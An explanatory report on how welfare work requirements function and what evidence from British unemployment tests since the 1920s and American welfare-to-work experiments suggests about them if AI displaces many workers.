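# Work Requirements in Welfare Programs if AI Displaces Workers on a Large Scale

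## What work requirements are and what they are meant to do

A work requirement is a rule that makes a benefit depend on working, searching for work or taking part in an approved activity. The Supplemental Nutrition Assistance Program (SNAP, or food stamps), which helps people on low incomes buy food, has one for adults aged 18 to 64, according to Benefit Bull's guide to the federal rules, *SNAP Work Requirements in 2026* (2026). Unless exempt, they must work or train for 80 hours a month, about eighteen and a half hours a week, or they can receive food stamps for only three months in 36. Volunteering also counts, as Ludden (2026) reported for NPR in *She retired early to care for family*. CBS News' *Millions of Americans are losing SNAP benefits* (September 2026) features Lori Covelli, a 53-year-old unemployed social worker. Without an exemption, someone in her position has three months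 of benefits in which to find a part-time job, a course or a volunteer placement, and must also document the hours.

### The forms a condition takes

The three-month rule is a time limit, which is the maximum period a program pays a benefit to someone who does not meet the work requirement. A sanction cuts or stops a benefit because the recipient broke a condition, and it can come long before any time limit runs out. Some programs allow a job-availability waiver, which suspends the work requirement in an area where officials judge jobs to be scarce. A trigger is the measured level, such as a particular unemployment rate, at which a government suspends or changes a rule.

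Conditions also differ in what the claimant has to do. Under a job-search requirement, claimants must look for work and show that they did. EconoFact's *Efficacy of Safety Net Work Requirements for Parents* (2025) describes a state that refers some parents on food stamps to a program where they meet a caseworker, watch videos on writing a résumé and apply for a minimum number of jobs. Other programs make claimants attend a training course or take an unpaid placement with an employer. A work test goes further and makes claimants do state-provided work in return for the benefit. Policymakers use the word "activation" for all policies that push or help claimants towards work through search rules, advice, training or placements.

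People must prove that they meet each of these conditions, which can be difficult in itself. In a procedural denial, someone loses or is refused a benefit because paperwork is missing, not because they failed to meet the condition. Someone with several small jobs may work well over 80 hours and still be at risk, because they need separate documents for each employer.

How hard a work requirement is to meet depends partly on the type of benefit. People earn unemployment insurance through past work. In the United States it usually lasts up to 26 weeks, and claimants must search for a job while they receive it. Means-tested benefits such as food stamps go to people with low incomes, whether or not they have worked. Some recipients have long gaps in employment or little or no work history, and a rule that requires steady hours is much harder for them to meet.

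### Why governments attach conditions

The most common argument for work requirements is that they offset the disincentive to work that means-tested benefits can create. In economists' standard model of labor supply, such a benefit leads people to work less because a household with more unearned money needs wages less, and because earning more can reduce its benefit. The model assumes that people can choose their hours, but EconoFact points out that many low-wage workers cannot, because their employers set volatile schedules or because they lack childcare or transport.

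Governments also want to confine benefits to people who need them. Officials can often see what a claimant earns but not what that person could earn by trying. A work requirement can help them identify people in need if only those without better options will accept it.

Reciprocity is the moral argument that people who receive public money owe some effort in return. Philosophers disagree about whether this duty still holds when no work is available. The political argument is that voters and legislators may accept a conditional benefit where they would reject an unconditional one. The pandemic-era expansion of the American Child Tax Credit, for example, lapsed after Congress could not agree on whether it should carry a work requirement. Evidence on employment cannot settle either argument, because neither depends on work requirements getting anyone into a job.

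### The economic case, with two claimants

The best-known formal treatment of the sorting argument is Besley and Coate's *Workfare versus Welfare* (1992). It models a government that wants everyone to reach a minimum income at the lowest cost to the budget but cannot tell who has good job prospects. In the model, the required work produces nothing, so its only use is to reveal who needs the money.

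In a hypothetical example, the minimum income is $400 a week. Ann can earn $10 an hour and works 20 hours, which leaves her $200 short. Ben earns $30 an hour for 40 hours, or $1,200. If officials cannot observe earnings and pay $200 to anyone who claims to be poor, Ann and Ben both collect, and the state spends $400.

Suppose the state now requires anyone who claims the benefit to work 11 hours a week for it. Ann gives up 11 hours of her job and earns only $90, so her benefit has to rise to $310 to bring her to the minimum. Ben would lose $330 in wages to collect the $310 benefit, so he doesn't claim it. The state spends $310 instead of $400, and Ann still has $400 to live on. Ben would break even at ten hours, which is Ann's $200 shortfall divided by the $20 difference between their wages.

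The saving depends on Ben having a good job to go back to. Suppose his occupation disappears and the best job he can find is like Ann's, 20 hours at $10 an hour. Both now claim with or without the work test, so the test screens out nobody. It raises the bill from $400 to $620 because the state has to replace the wages that the required work keeps them from earning. Besley and Coate's general rule is that the work test is sure to be cheaper if the low wage is smaller than the high wage multiplied by the share of people who can earn the high one. With wages of $10 and $30, this condition holds when the share is above a third.

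Lower wages at the bottom, however, strengthen the case for a work test. If Ann could earn nothing, the test would not displace any wages, and screening would add no cost. Widespread job loss would therefore weaken the case by increasing the number of people who truly need help, but strengthen it by reducing the wages they would give up to meet the test. In the model, the test would cost exactly as much as cash aid if neither Ann nor Ben could earn anything. In practice, the state would also have to pay for supervision, though it might get some useful work in return.

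Besley and Coate acknowledge limits to the argument. It is weaker where the state can observe earnings, as it mostly can in rich countries, since Ben would then have to cut his hours to under seven a week to look as poor as Ann. It also assumes that poor people can work, but some have bad backs or mental illnesses that officials cannot easily verify. Besley and Coate also considered requiring work in the private sector, which is closer to the 80-hour rule, but noted that people may fail to find the hours "through no fault of their own" and that officials must then separate those who tried from those who shirked.

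The same article examines a deterrent argument, which holds that attaching an unpleasant condition to aid gives people a reason to avoid poverty, for instance by finishing school. The English Poor Law of 1834 rested on this idea and offered relief in workhouses that were meant to be worse than the lowest-paid independent labor. Besley and Coate found that a small requirement deters nobody. In the example, Ann works 20 hours and has $400 whether the state demands 11 of those hours or none. Only a demand well above the 20 hours she would work anyway makes her worse off. The deterrent argument also fails if the government cares about poor people's well-being, including the burden of their work, and not just their income.

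### How a condition changes behavior

Work requirements are meant to get claimants to apply for more jobs or accept one sooner. They can also have a threat effect, in which people leave a benefit, or never claim it, because of the obligation that comes with it.

From October 1994, for example, Kentucky gave new unemployment insurance claimants a score from 1 to 20 based on how long they would probably stay on benefits, and required high scorers to attend reemployment services. When an office had too few places for everyone with the same score, it chose at random who had to go. *Is the Threat of Reemployment Services More Effective than the Services Themselves?* (Black, Smith and colleagues, 2002) compared 1,236 claimants who were required to attend with 745 who were excused. Those required to attend drew benefits for about 2.2 fewer weeks, though a fault in the records may have inflated that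 figure, and earned about $1,050 more over the year. Much of the difference appeared when claimants received the letter announcing the requirement, before any services had begun. Most of the services took only four to six hours, so the people who stopped claiming benefits on receiving the letter probably had jobs available to them. Kentucky's economy was also extremely strong in those years.

A third possibility is the screening effect, in which an obligation changes who receives a benefit. It can deter people who do not need the benefit, such as Ben, or shut out people who do, such as a sick person who cannot assemble the medical evidence. A count of claimants does not distinguish between these cases.

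Conditions can also slow people's movement into ordinary jobs while they are in a program, which is called the lock-in effect. Employment and training programs for food stamp recipients take an average of 12 hours a week for ten weeks, which leaves less time to look for work. Finally, a displacement effect occurs when a participant gets a job at the expense of a jobseeker outside the program, so total employment does not change.

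A fall in claims is not evidence of a rise in employment, because people also leave benefits without finding a job, for example when they move in with a relative or their paperwork is lost. CBS News reported that more than five million Americans had lost food stamps since 2025, but that figure does not show how many of them were working afterwards. In a study described by EconoFact, referring parents to a job-search program reduced a household's food benefits by $669 over six months, while employment and earnings did not change significantly. The researchers could rule out an increase in earnings of more than $68 a quarter. Parents with the least work history lost the most.

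### How evaluators measure effects

To measure the effect of a condition, researchers need to estimate what the same people would have done without it. Random assignment makes this possible because the people subject to the condition and those exempt from it are, on average, alike in other ways. Without random assignment, researchers look for a nearly arbitrary cutoff in the rules. In the food stamp study, parents became subject to the work requirement when their youngest child turned six, so the researchers compared families whose youngest child turned six just before their eligibility came up for renewal with those whose youngest child turned six just after. Other researchers compare areas that apply a rule with similar areas that do not, but this is less reliable because places differ in many ways besides their welfare rules.

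Even a perfect lottery can give a misleading estimate of a program's total effect. If the people who must search harder take jobs that the comparison group would have got, the comparison group does worse than it would have without the program, and the gap between the groups exaggerates the benefit. *Do Labor Market Policies Have Displacement Effects?* (Crépon, Duflo and colleagues, 2012) describes an experiment in France designed to detect this. The program offered young graduates intensive job counseling, which they could decline, so the experiment tested the effect of giving some people help with searching, not the effect of sanctions. The researchers randomly assigned each of 235 local labor markets a share of jobseekers to be offered the program, from none to all, and then randomly chose the individuals.

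After eight months, graduates who were offered counseling were 2.5 percentage points more likely to have a stable job than graduates in the same areas who were not. But those without an offer were 2.1 points less likely to have one than graduates in areas with no program, so the net gain was about 0.4 points, too small to distinguish from zero. An ordinary trial would have measured only the first difference, and the program would have looked like a success. According to the research network J-PAL, whose summary gives these figures, the gap between the groups had vanished after a year, and in the most competitive job markets the graduates without an offer were 7.7 points behind.

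The evidence of displacement is uncertain. The 2.1-point loss only just reaches the loosest conventional standard of statistical significance, and it did not grow with the share of jobseekers in the program, as it should if the program displaced other jobseekers. Crépon and colleagues also cite a study of a British program for unemployed young people that found no significant displacement. But their own evidence of displacement was strongest where the labor market was weak, which fits the theory they were testing. In standard models, employers create more jobs when people search harder. Under job rationing, meaning there are too few jobs however hard people search, employers do not, and extra effort mostly changes who gets hired.

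### Structural unemployment

The effect of work requirements depends partly on whether jobs are scarce temporarily or permanently. Structural unemployment is lasting joblessness caused by a loss of demand for an industry, place or skill, rather than by a passing slump. After a slump, employers hire again, often for the same work, and a claimant who keeps searching will eventually find a job. A miner whose pit has closed can search just as hard without finding a mining job, because the job no longer exists.

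Large-scale displacement by AI would look more like the pit closure. Employers would no longer need a skill, and a recovery in the wider economy would not be enough to bring the old jobs back. Moving might also help less, because a mine closure doesn't change what employers in the next county need, while software is available to all of them at once. Economists disagree about how much work AI will take over and how quickly new jobs would replace the old. Many of the people affected, though, would be more like Ben than Ann, with good wages and a solid work record before they lost their jobs. In the United States they would typically start on unemployment insurance, which usually runs out after 26 weeks. Those still without work would then have to turn to means-tested programs and their 80-hour rules.

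## Britain: job-search tests in the 1920s and after the coal closures

In the twentieth century, Britain twice applied strict job-search requirements to people whose industries had permanently shrunk. The first time was in the 1920s, when coal, shipbuilding and other old export trades failed to recover from the slump of 1920–21. The second came after the pit closures of the 1980s, in many of the same districts.

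Compulsory unemployment insurance began in 1911 with five trades and about 2.5 million workers. A worker could draw one week of benefit for every five weeks of contributions, up to 15 weeks a year. *Who were the Unemployed?* (Whiteside, 2015) describes how ministers relied on this rule to separate regular workers from people they considered idle. In 1920 Parliament extended the scheme to nearly all manual workers, and within months unemployment soared. The government was afraid to send former soldiers to the Poor Law, so it let people without a contribution record draw benefits against payments they would make when trade revived. Trade did not revive, and contribution records no longer separated regular workers from the rest. Officials began to decide who deserved benefits by looking at claimants' search for work instead.

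### The "genuinely seeking work" test

The rule began in 1921 as a condition of these extended benefits, although Whiteside dates it to 1922. In 1924 a minority Labour government, divided over whether it could afford to end means-testing, compromised by applying the rule to every claim. According to Hansard (1927), the official report of Parliament, a claimant had to show "that he is genuinely seeking work, but unable to obtain suitable employment".

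Long-term claimants had to look for work across at least three square miles around their homes. After 12 weeks on benefit they faced a review, at which officials asked how many firms they had visited, how far they had traveled, whether they had looked outside their own district and whether they had gone past the factory gate. Accepting a workmate's word that there were no jobs, instead of asking a manager, could count against them. A claimant could lose six months of benefit for one slip, Whiteside writes, even in a town with no work.

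An insurance officer made the first decision on a claim. The claimant could appeal to a court of referees, chaired by a lawyer with members from unions and employers, and then to an official called the Umpire, whose rulings set precedents. In 1926 the Umpire ruled that the most important fact in job-search cases was "the state of the claimant's mind". That made a shortage of jobs a weak defense. A shipyard worker could lose his benefit for not asking for work, even if he knew that no yard within reach was hiring.

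Women fared worst under these tests. From 1922, labour exchanges had to offer women claiming benefit jobs as domestic servants. A woman who refused lost her benefit for turning down suitable work, and one who accepted left the insurance scheme, which did not cover servants. A 1925 rule also let the minister refuse benefit to married women whose husbands had jobs. This hurt families in the textile and pottery districts, who had long needed two wages.

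The case of Rose Strudwick, which an MP raised in 1926, shows how the test treated someone who could no longer get work in her occupation. According to Hansard (1926), Strudwick lost her job as a bookstall assistant and wanted another, but employers now gave that work to boys and she was too old for it. After 12 weeks an official interviewed her, noted that she would not consider domestic service and seemed to be making little effort to find anything else, and refused her benefit. Many claimants had no union to speak for them, but Strudwick did, and the MP said that the court of referees reversed the decision as soon as her union had explained the facts.

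Workers whose employers cooperated could often avoid the interview. Some firms spread the available work over all their staff, and the state topped up the reduced wages with unemployment benefit. A senior official later testified that about a million of the three million claims in June 1921 came from people on short time. The Bradford dyeing trade used this arrangement to keep a 60 percent surplus of labor. Whiteside notes that short-time workers often escaped the 12-week review because they kept paying contributions. A dyer working two days a week could therefore draw benefit without having to prove that he was looking for work, as a miner from a closed pit had to.

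### Refusals and the supply of jobs

Alan Deacon's *In Search of the Scrounger* (1976), the main history of the test, puts the number of claims refused under it between 1921 and 1930 at nearly three million. Ministers told Parliament that officials rejected 60,738 claims on this ground in the six months to May 1924, or 5.3 percent of those they considered (Hansard, 1924). For January 1925 to May 1927, ministers reported 316,261 refusals, of which the courts of referees reversed 48,222, about 15 percent (Hansard, 1927). Over the same period, local committees turned down another 720,254 applications for extended benefit because the applicants had not made every reasonable effort to find work or would not accept it. These figures count decisions, so one person could appear many times.

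From April 1928 to January 1929, insurance officers refused 189,509 of 7.4 million fresh and renewed claims, or about 2.5 percent, the minister's deputy told the Commons (Hansard, 1929). The rate was low partly because many of those claims came from people with short, repeated spells out of work, who had little to fear from a review. Claimants with long spells ran a much higher risk of refusal.

The number of refusals also varied widely over short periods. The four-month totals below come from answers in Hansard (January 1930) and Hansard (February 1930).

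| Four months ending | Refusals as "not genuinely seeking work" |
|---|---|
| September 1928 | 62,501 |
| January 1929 | 143,523 |
| September 1929 | 95,403 |
| January 1930 | 56,935 |

The number of people shirking their job search is unlikely to have more than doubled in the autumn of 1928 and then fallen by 60 percent within a year. The number of people out of work did not fall in that year, but the procedure had changed by the end of it, because a new Labour government had told insurance officers to take advice from local boards of assessors before deciding claims.

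Officials could refuse benefit without pointing to a job that the claimant could have had, however few vacancies there were in the district. The law had no equivalent of a job-availability waiver. When an MP asked the Conservative minister in 1928 to lift the job-search condition for workers laid off for a few days while machinery was under repair, the reply in Hansard (1928) was that the condition was statutory and "I have no power to waive it". At a conference in Derby in January 1929, local authorities, including five county boroughs and ten of the boards that ran poor relief, called unanimously for the government to suspend the clause, arguing that it pushed the cost of supporting the unemployed onto local taxpayers.

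The government answered that it would be wrong to pay people who did not meet the condition, and that claimants could appeal. It added that the number of insured men on poor relief outside the workhouse had fallen from 99,000 to 68,000 in the year to November 1928, although registered unemployment among men had risen by more than 153,000. These figures are a fair reply to the complaint about local costs, but they don't show how the refused claimants were living. A man who moved in with his parents or lived on his wife's wages would appear in neither count.

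People also disagreed about whether the test caught the right claimants. According to Hansard, one MP argued in the repeal debate that the work-shy were often "plausible gentlemen with rather glib tongues" who got through, while honest workers failed. Besley and Coate's model of the work test assumes that an obligation is a greater burden on people who have better options. An interview about one's efforts to find work doesn't meet that assumption, because it is easiest for people who talk well and keep records, whatever their chances of a job.

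### Repeal and the argument over benefits

Margaret Bondfield, Minister of Labour from June 1929, told the Commons that the statute was the main cause of the hardship and that only new legislation would end it (Hansard, October 1929). Parliament abolished the condition in an act that took effect in March 1930. From then on, officials generally had to show that a claimant had refused a suitable job or ignored a written instruction, which moved the burden of proof from the claimant to the state. When an MP asked how many extra people were drawing benefit as a result, Bondfield replied that no separate figures existed (Hansard, June 1930). Unemployment was by then climbing steeply with the world slump, so no one can tell how much of the rise in claims came from the repeal.

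The insurance fund sank further into debt, and during the financial crisis of 1931 the government introduced a household means test for people who had used up their insurance rights. They no longer had to prove that they were searching for work as they had in the 1920s, but they had to show that their families could not support them, and officials counted the income of everyone in the home. Whiteside compares the test to the destitution test of the Poor Law, and the anger it caused contributed to the hunger marches of the 1930s.

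Economists later argued over whether benefits had kept people out of work. Benjamin and Kochin (1979), in *Searching for an Explanation of Unemployment in Interwar Britain*, related each year's unemployment to output and to the ratio of benefits to wages. They concluded that generous benefits had raised unemployment by several percentage points, and argued that the jobless of the mid-1930s were largely out of work by choice. If they were right, a test of willingness to work addressed the real problem.

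In 1982 the economists Paul Ormerod and David Worswick replied that the result depended heavily on the choice of years, showing that the estimated effect of benefits changed sharply when they moved the starting date. In 1987 Barry Eichengreen used records of individual London households and found that benefits had very little effect on unemployment among household heads and a larger effect among other family members. More recently, the working paper *Interwar U.K. unemployment* reproduced Benjamin and Kochin's regression. But when it added income tax rates and observations from the First World War, the evidence shifted from benefits towards taxes on capital income as the explanation.

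Whiteside's history raises a further difficulty with these regressions, because their unemployment rates come from the insurance scheme, whose rules on who could register and claim changed almost every year. When clerks struck people off for not seeking work, they reduced the measured unemployment that economists later tried to explain.

On balance, the evidence points to a shortage of demand as the main cause of unemployment, with benefits adding a little, particularly among people who were not their household's main earner. Cook's *The Work Ethic in the 1930s* reports that Britain never had fewer than a million registered unemployed between 1921 and 1939, and that the number peaked at nearly three million in the winter of 1932–33. The search test was in force for the first nine of those years.

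### Restart interviews after the closures

The coal industry employed well over 200,000 people in Britain at the start of the 1980s and fewer than 20,000 by the mid-1990s. Most of the pits closed in the decade after the strike of 1984–85, and steel, shipbuilding and engineering also lost jobs. By 1987, 1.3 million people had been out of work for more than a year, and they made up over 40 percent of the unemployed, up from 25 percent in 1979.

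In response, the government introduced the Restart program nationally in April 1987. Everyone approaching six months on benefits received a letter calling them to an interview of 15 to 25 minutes at a Jobcentre, the state employment office. A counselor went through their work history, advised them on looking for work and sometimes rang an employer or referred them to a course. Anyone still unemployed came back every six months. Claimants who ignored three letters could lose their benefit until they attended. The interview also checked whether claimants were available for work, a condition that benefit offices had not enforced rigorously for years.

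In 1989 the Employment Service, which ran the Jobcentres, tested the interview in a randomized experiment. It drew a random sample of 8,925 people who were about to reach six months of unemployment and randomly chose 582 of them as a control group, whose interviews it delayed by six months. *The Long-Run Effects of Unemployment Monitoring and Work-Search Programs* (Dolton and O'Neill, 2002) follows both groups through benefit records for five years. Because the control group was also interviewed eventually, the comparison measures the effect of having the interview six months sooner.

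In the first six months, the share of people claiming benefits was ten percentage points lower among those called to an interview than in the control group. The gap shrank to about one point once the control group had its own interviews. It widened again to six points over the following year and stayed there for the remaining three years. The lasting effect was entirely among men, whose unemployment rate after five years was six points lower than the control group's.

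To find out whether the letter or the interview mattered, Dolton and O'Neill looked at the fifth of the called group who never attended, and so had received a threat but no help. When Dolton and O'Neill left these people out, the early gap between the groups disappeared, which suggests that most of the short-run effect was a threat effect, as in Kentucky. The method probably overstates the threat effect, because some of the absentees had found jobs. The long-run gap remained, which suggests that it came from the advice and referrals.

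The survey that accompanied the experiment shows that the program's main effect on men was to keep them in the labor market. At the end of 1989, 22 percent of the men called to interview were in full-time work and 10 percent were in part-time work, against 20 percent and 7 percent of the control group. The gap was larger among men who had left the labor force, at 10 percent of those called to interview and 16 percent of the control group. When recession came in 1991, the men who had stayed in touch with the labor market coped better. A quarter of the women in both groups had stopped looking for work, and some told counselors that they could work only very restricted hours.

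Restart was also cheap. An interview cost about £15, and even if every man had gone on to a course or job club costing £110, the saving in benefits over five years would have exceeded the costs by £494 a head.

It is less clear how far this applies in a place without jobs. The experiment sampled the whole country at the end of a boom, and Dolton and O'Neill acknowledge that it overstates the gain if the interviewed men took jobs from others. They doubt that this happened on a large scale. Only 1 percent of the called group was offered a job through a counselor, and a separate study of national figures credited Restart with a large part of the fall in long-term unemployment in the late 1980s. Dolton and O'Neill also estimate that people stayed unemployed longer where local unemployment had been rising when they lost their jobs.

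### Jobseeker's Allowance

On 7 October 1996 the government replaced the existing unemployment benefits with Jobseeker's Allowance (JSA) and tightened the conditions. Each claimant signed an agreement listing specific steps, such as how many employers to contact each week, and kept a diary that officials checked every fortnight. After 13 weeks claimants had to widen their search and could no longer refuse a job for being outside their usual occupation. The contributory benefit now ran out after six months instead of twelve, but this had little effect because most claimants were already on the means-tested benefit. JSA did not include counseling like Restart's.

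The number of claimants fell at a record pace. Manning (2009), in *You can't always get what you want*, found that many people left the benefit but most did not move into work. Those who had searched least were the most likely to leave. Manning found no evidence that the new rules made anyone search harder.

Petrongolo (2009), in *The long-term effects of job search requirements*, explains how a search rule can produce that result. Suppose, for illustration, that the old rules in practice required two job applications a week and the new ones require five. Someone who already sends six is unaffected. Among those who send three, some will go up to five to keep the benefit, as the government intends. Others will decide that the benefit is not worth the trouble and stop claiming. Since they no longer have to search to keep it, they may drop to one. The lower the benefit, and the easier it is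 to get another one with no search condition, the more people will stop claiming. JSA paid a single adult £47.90 a week, about 14 percent of average male earnings.

Petrongolo tested this with a 1 percent sample of British social security records, which link benefits to later earnings. The new rules applied at once to existing as well as new claimants, which left no clear comparison group. Petrongolo therefore compared men who became unemployed in the three months after the start date with those who had done so the previous spring, about half of whom had left benefits before the new rules could reach them. Petrongolo also made the same comparison for 1997 and 1998 to remove ordinary differences between spring and autumn.

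Men who came under the new rules from the beginning were 4 to 5 percent less likely to have any earnings in the following year, and that gap took four years to close. Their annual earnings were about £600 lower at first, and some loss persisted for four to five years. Six months after leaving unemployment, they were also 2.5 to 3 percent more likely to be on Incapacity Benefit, the payment for people too ill to work.

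These estimates rest on a comparison of men who lost their jobs in different seasons, which is weaker evidence than Restart's lottery. Petrongolo took several precautions, including a check for a false effect in 1997, when no reform took place, and the result held. Because half of the comparison group eventually came under the rules too, the true effects may be larger than measured. The finding on benefits is solid, since every study of JSA found that it moved people off the claimant count. A smaller study of Northern Ireland, which Petrongolo cites, supports this finding. People there left the benefit much more slowly when benefit offices closed for refurbishment and excused them from signing on.

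Restart and JSA both enforced job search, but their results for men were very different, most likely because Restart included help and JSA did not. But the timing also differed, and the two studies measure different things, since the control group in the Restart experiment eventually had the interview too.

### From unemployment to incapacity benefits

The move onto incapacity benefits had begun long before JSA. The number of working-age people on them roughly tripled between the late 1970s and the mid-1990s. These benefits generally paid more than unemployment benefits and required no job search, and people with enough contributions could draw them without a means test. In the coalfields, older men who were out of work usually ended up on them.

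Christina Beatty and Steve Fothergill, of Sheffield Hallam University, noticed that registered unemployment in the coalfields had barely risen during the 1980s, although the main employer was closing. To find out where the miners had gone, they compared male job losses in these districts between the 1981 and 1991 censuses with every adjustment that could have offset them, in *Labour Market Adjustment in Areas of Chronic Industrial Decline* (1996). Some men had moved away and others had begun to commute. The largest adjustment was that men had left the labor force, and many of them described themselves as permanently sick.

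Beatty and Fothergill called much of this "hidden unemployment", and they later extended the estimate to the whole country. Their benchmark is the share of people on incapacity benefits in the parts of southern England where almost anyone who wants a job can find one. They add an allowance for the worse underlying health of other districts and count anything above that level as hidden unemployment. In a hypothetical district where 12 percent of adults are on incapacity benefits, a benchmark of 3 percent and an allowance of 4 points for poor health would leave 5 percent as hidden unemployed.

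A later study, with Tony Gore as a third author, applied the method to April 2012 and estimated "real" unemployment at more than 3.4 million. The official count of claimants was 1.5 million and the survey measure about 2.5 million. About 900,000 of the difference were people on incapacity benefits. The estimates were highest in the old industrial areas of Wales, Scotland and northern England, where unemployment rates alone would suggest that the problem had largely gone away. Any rule triggered by the official unemployment rate would miss these people.

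Critics object that the method attributes whatever the health allowance misses to a lack of jobs. Mining damaged men's lungs, joints and hands, and some of that damage appears years after the pit has closed. Losing a job can also cause real illness. A benefit paid at one national rate is also worth more relative to local wages in Merthyr Tydfil than in Surrey. Finally, most people on incapacity benefits do not look for work, so they do not meet the usual definition of unemployment.

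Beatty and Fothergill argue, without accusing claimants of fraud, that a man with a bad back can be unfit for most of the jobs on offer and would still have been working if the pit had stayed open, because a large employer short of labor finds him something he can do. The history of the 1920s supports them. Officials in that decade sent older and less healthy claimants to the sickness insurance scheme, and employers in heavy industry dismissed such workers first. The Government Actuary complained in 1936 that harsh unemployment rules caused a considerable part of disablement payments. When the Second World War made labor scarce, officials extensively revised their judgments about who was fit.

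The national totals are therefore uncertain, because they depend on how much allowance is made for ill health. It is much harder to dispute that many people in these districts moved from work to sickness benefits because the jobs had gone. Petrongolo found that a stricter job-search rule also moved a few more men onto sickness benefits, though the overall rise in incapacity claims after 1996 was much smaller than the fall in registered unemployment.

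Other people drop out of both systems. In 2014 the Office for Budget Responsibility (OBR), Britain's fiscal watchdog, found that the number of JSA claimants was falling faster than unemployment as measured by surveys. The OBR's *The ratio of JSA claimants to LFS unemployed* (2014) lists people who were looking for jobs without claiming unemployment benefits as one possible contributor.

### Universal Credit

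Universal Credit, which the government began to introduce in 2013, combines six means-tested benefits. The last claimants of means-tested JSA moved to it in March 2026. An unemployed claimant in good health normally agrees to spend up to 35 hours a week looking for work. Since 2022 claimants have had to look beyond their usual occupation after at most four weeks, compared with 13 under the original JSA rules. This can make people leave a trade too soon if its slump is temporary, but an early push towards other work makes more sense if the trade has gone, provided there is other work to move into.

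On 30 March 2020, as the pandemic closed much of the economy, the government suspended these conditions for three months. About 950,000 people had applied for Universal Credit in the second half of that month, and Jobcentres needed their staff to process the payments. Ministers acted within days, without waiting for any trigger, something the minister of 1928 had said the law did not allow. They began to restore the conditions in July, while unemployment was still rising. We cannot tell from this episode what the conditions achieve, because lockdowns and a wage subsidy for millions of workers came at the same time. Experiments in Finland, the Netherlands and Germany provide clearer evidence of their effects.

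Sanctions take away some or all of a claimant's standard allowance, for a week or two after a first missed appointment and for up to six months after repeated refusals of work. In April 2023 the Department for Work and Pensions, which runs the system, released *The Impact of Benefit Sanctions on Employment Outcomes*, a draft study it had previously declined to publish. The study compared claimants who had been sanctioned with similar claimants who had not, or not yet. The sanctioned claimants were slower to move into jobs that paid enough to end the search requirement, and earned less in those jobs.

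This evidence is awkward for a department that defends sanctions as a way into work, but it covers only part of their effect. Sanctioned claimants may differ from others in ways the records miss, such as having a family crisis that makes them miss appointments and keeps them from working. More importantly, the comparison leaves out the effect of the threat itself, because claimants who avoided a sanction faced the same threat. *Do work search requirements work* (2023), an Institute for Fiscal Studies paper on a British reform for single parents, notes that almost all research on conditions measures how quickly people leave benefits, and so reveals little about those who never claim.

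In the department's statistics for 2025, about nine in ten sanctions followed a missed interview. As in the 1920s, the system mostly penalizes people for failing a procedure and rarely for turning down a job.

The most important change of 2026 is a cut to the extra Universal Credit payment for ill health for new claimants. Under the Universal Credit Act 2025, most people who qualify for it from April 2026 receive roughly £217 a month, about half the £430 that earlier claimants get. The standard allowance rises faster than prices, and ministers want to reduce the financial incentive to be classed as too ill to work. If Petrongolo's model is right, the smaller gap in payments should lead fewer people to move from job search to incapacity benefits. But many of these people will still have no job to go to, and will have less to live on, if Beatty and Fothergill are right about the old industrial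 districts.

The government has also begun to offer work itself, which was not part of the interviews of the 1920s. Under a guarantee it announced in late 2025, people aged 18 to 21 who have spent 18 months on Universal Credit looking for work are to get a six-month paid placement, and those who refuse it without good reason risk a sanction.

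## American welfare reform: the experiments, the 1996 law and two recessions

The best evidence that work requirements can raise employment comes from the United States, where researchers tested them on tens of thousands of single mothers from the 1980s onwards. These mothers received Aid to Families with Dependent Children (AFDC), a cash benefit for poor families that the federal government and the states funded jointly. Britain's Restart experiment had tested little more than an interview, but the American programs lasted months or years. They required mothers to take part, provided job clubs, classes and childcare, and allowed staff to cut the benefit of anyone who stayed away. The nonprofit research organization MDRC ran most of the tests, using a lottery to assign mothers to a program or to a control group that kept the benefit without the obligation.

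### Riverside

California's Greater Avenues for Independence (GAIN) program required welfare recipients to look for work or attend classes. MDRC's *GAIN* report followed 33,000 people who entered it in six counties between early 1988 and mid-1990. Most attention went to Riverside County, east of Los Angeles, where staff told everyone that work came first and that a low-paid job was worth taking. According to the Laura and John Arnold Foundation's *Social Programs That Work Review* (2017), the county judged its staff partly on how many people they placed in jobs. It also expected people in basic education classes to keep looking for work. Staff began enforcement proceedings against about a third of participants in their first year, but only 6 percent lost any benefit.

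Over three years, people in the Riverside program earned an average of $3,113 (49 percent) more than the control group and received $1,983 (15 percent) less in welfare, according to *Welfare Reform Notes* from WSIPP, a research institute that serves the Washington State legislature. Riverside had the lowest net cost of the six counties, at $1,597 per person compared with an average of $3,422. Earnings also rose and welfare payments fell in Alameda, Butte and San Diego, but by less.

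Many states concluded from this that pushing people into jobs works better than teaching them first. But the lottery took place within each county, so it showed that Riverside's program worked but couldn't show why it worked better than the others. Riverside differed from the other counties in its economy and its claimants as well as in its message. In *The Long-Term Gains from GAIN*, Hotz, Imbens and Klerman adjusted for differences in the people each county served, followed them for longer, and found that the work-first programs' early lead disappeared in later years. In a later version, *Evaluating the Differential Effects of Alternative Welfare-to-Work Training Components*, they concluded that training did relatively better in the long run. Their method attributes the remaining differences between counties to the mix of job search and education, but something else may have caused them.

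### Job search first or education first

The National Evaluation of Welfare-to-Work Strategies (NEWWS) covered 11 mandatory programs in seven cities and followed more than 40,000 single-parent families for five years each during the 1990s. In Atlanta, Grand Rapids and Riverside, MDRC set up two programs side by side and randomly assigned parents to one of them or to a control group. One program required parents to start with a job club and take the first job they could get. The other required them to start with classes, mostly in basic reading and math or for a high school equivalency certificate. The control group had no obligation.

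The earnings gains in the table are sums of the yearly gains over the control group that Hamilton reports for each program in *Moving People from Welfare to Work*. The unemployment rate is the local rate in the year the lottery began.

| Program | First activity | Local unemployment | Earnings gain over five years |
|---|---|---|---|
| Portland | Mixed | 6.6% | $5,149 (25%) |
| Riverside | Job search | 11.7% | $2,549 (17%) |
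| Atlanta | Job search | 6.2% | $2,459 (14%) |
| Grand Rapids | Job search | 5.5% | $1,552 (7%) |
| Columbus, one caseworker per family | Education | 4.6% | $2,054 (8%) |
| Atlanta | Education | 6.2% | $2,017 (12%) |
| Detroit | Education | 8.0% | $1,460 (7%) |
| Columbus, two caseworkers per family | Education | 4.6% | $1,411 (6%) |
| Riverside | Education | 11.7% | $1,360 (12%) |
| Grand Rapids | Education | 5.5% | $846 (4%) |
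| Oklahoma City | Education | 5.6% | $116 (1%) |

Riverside's education program took only people without a high school diploma or basic skills, so its gain is not directly comparable with the gain from job search there. In Atlanta and Grand Rapids the job-search and education groups were alike, and the job-search group earned more in both cities. In the first two years its lead was between $219 and $448 a year, depending on the city. The gap then narrowed, and over the full five years it was mostly too small to distinguish from chance.

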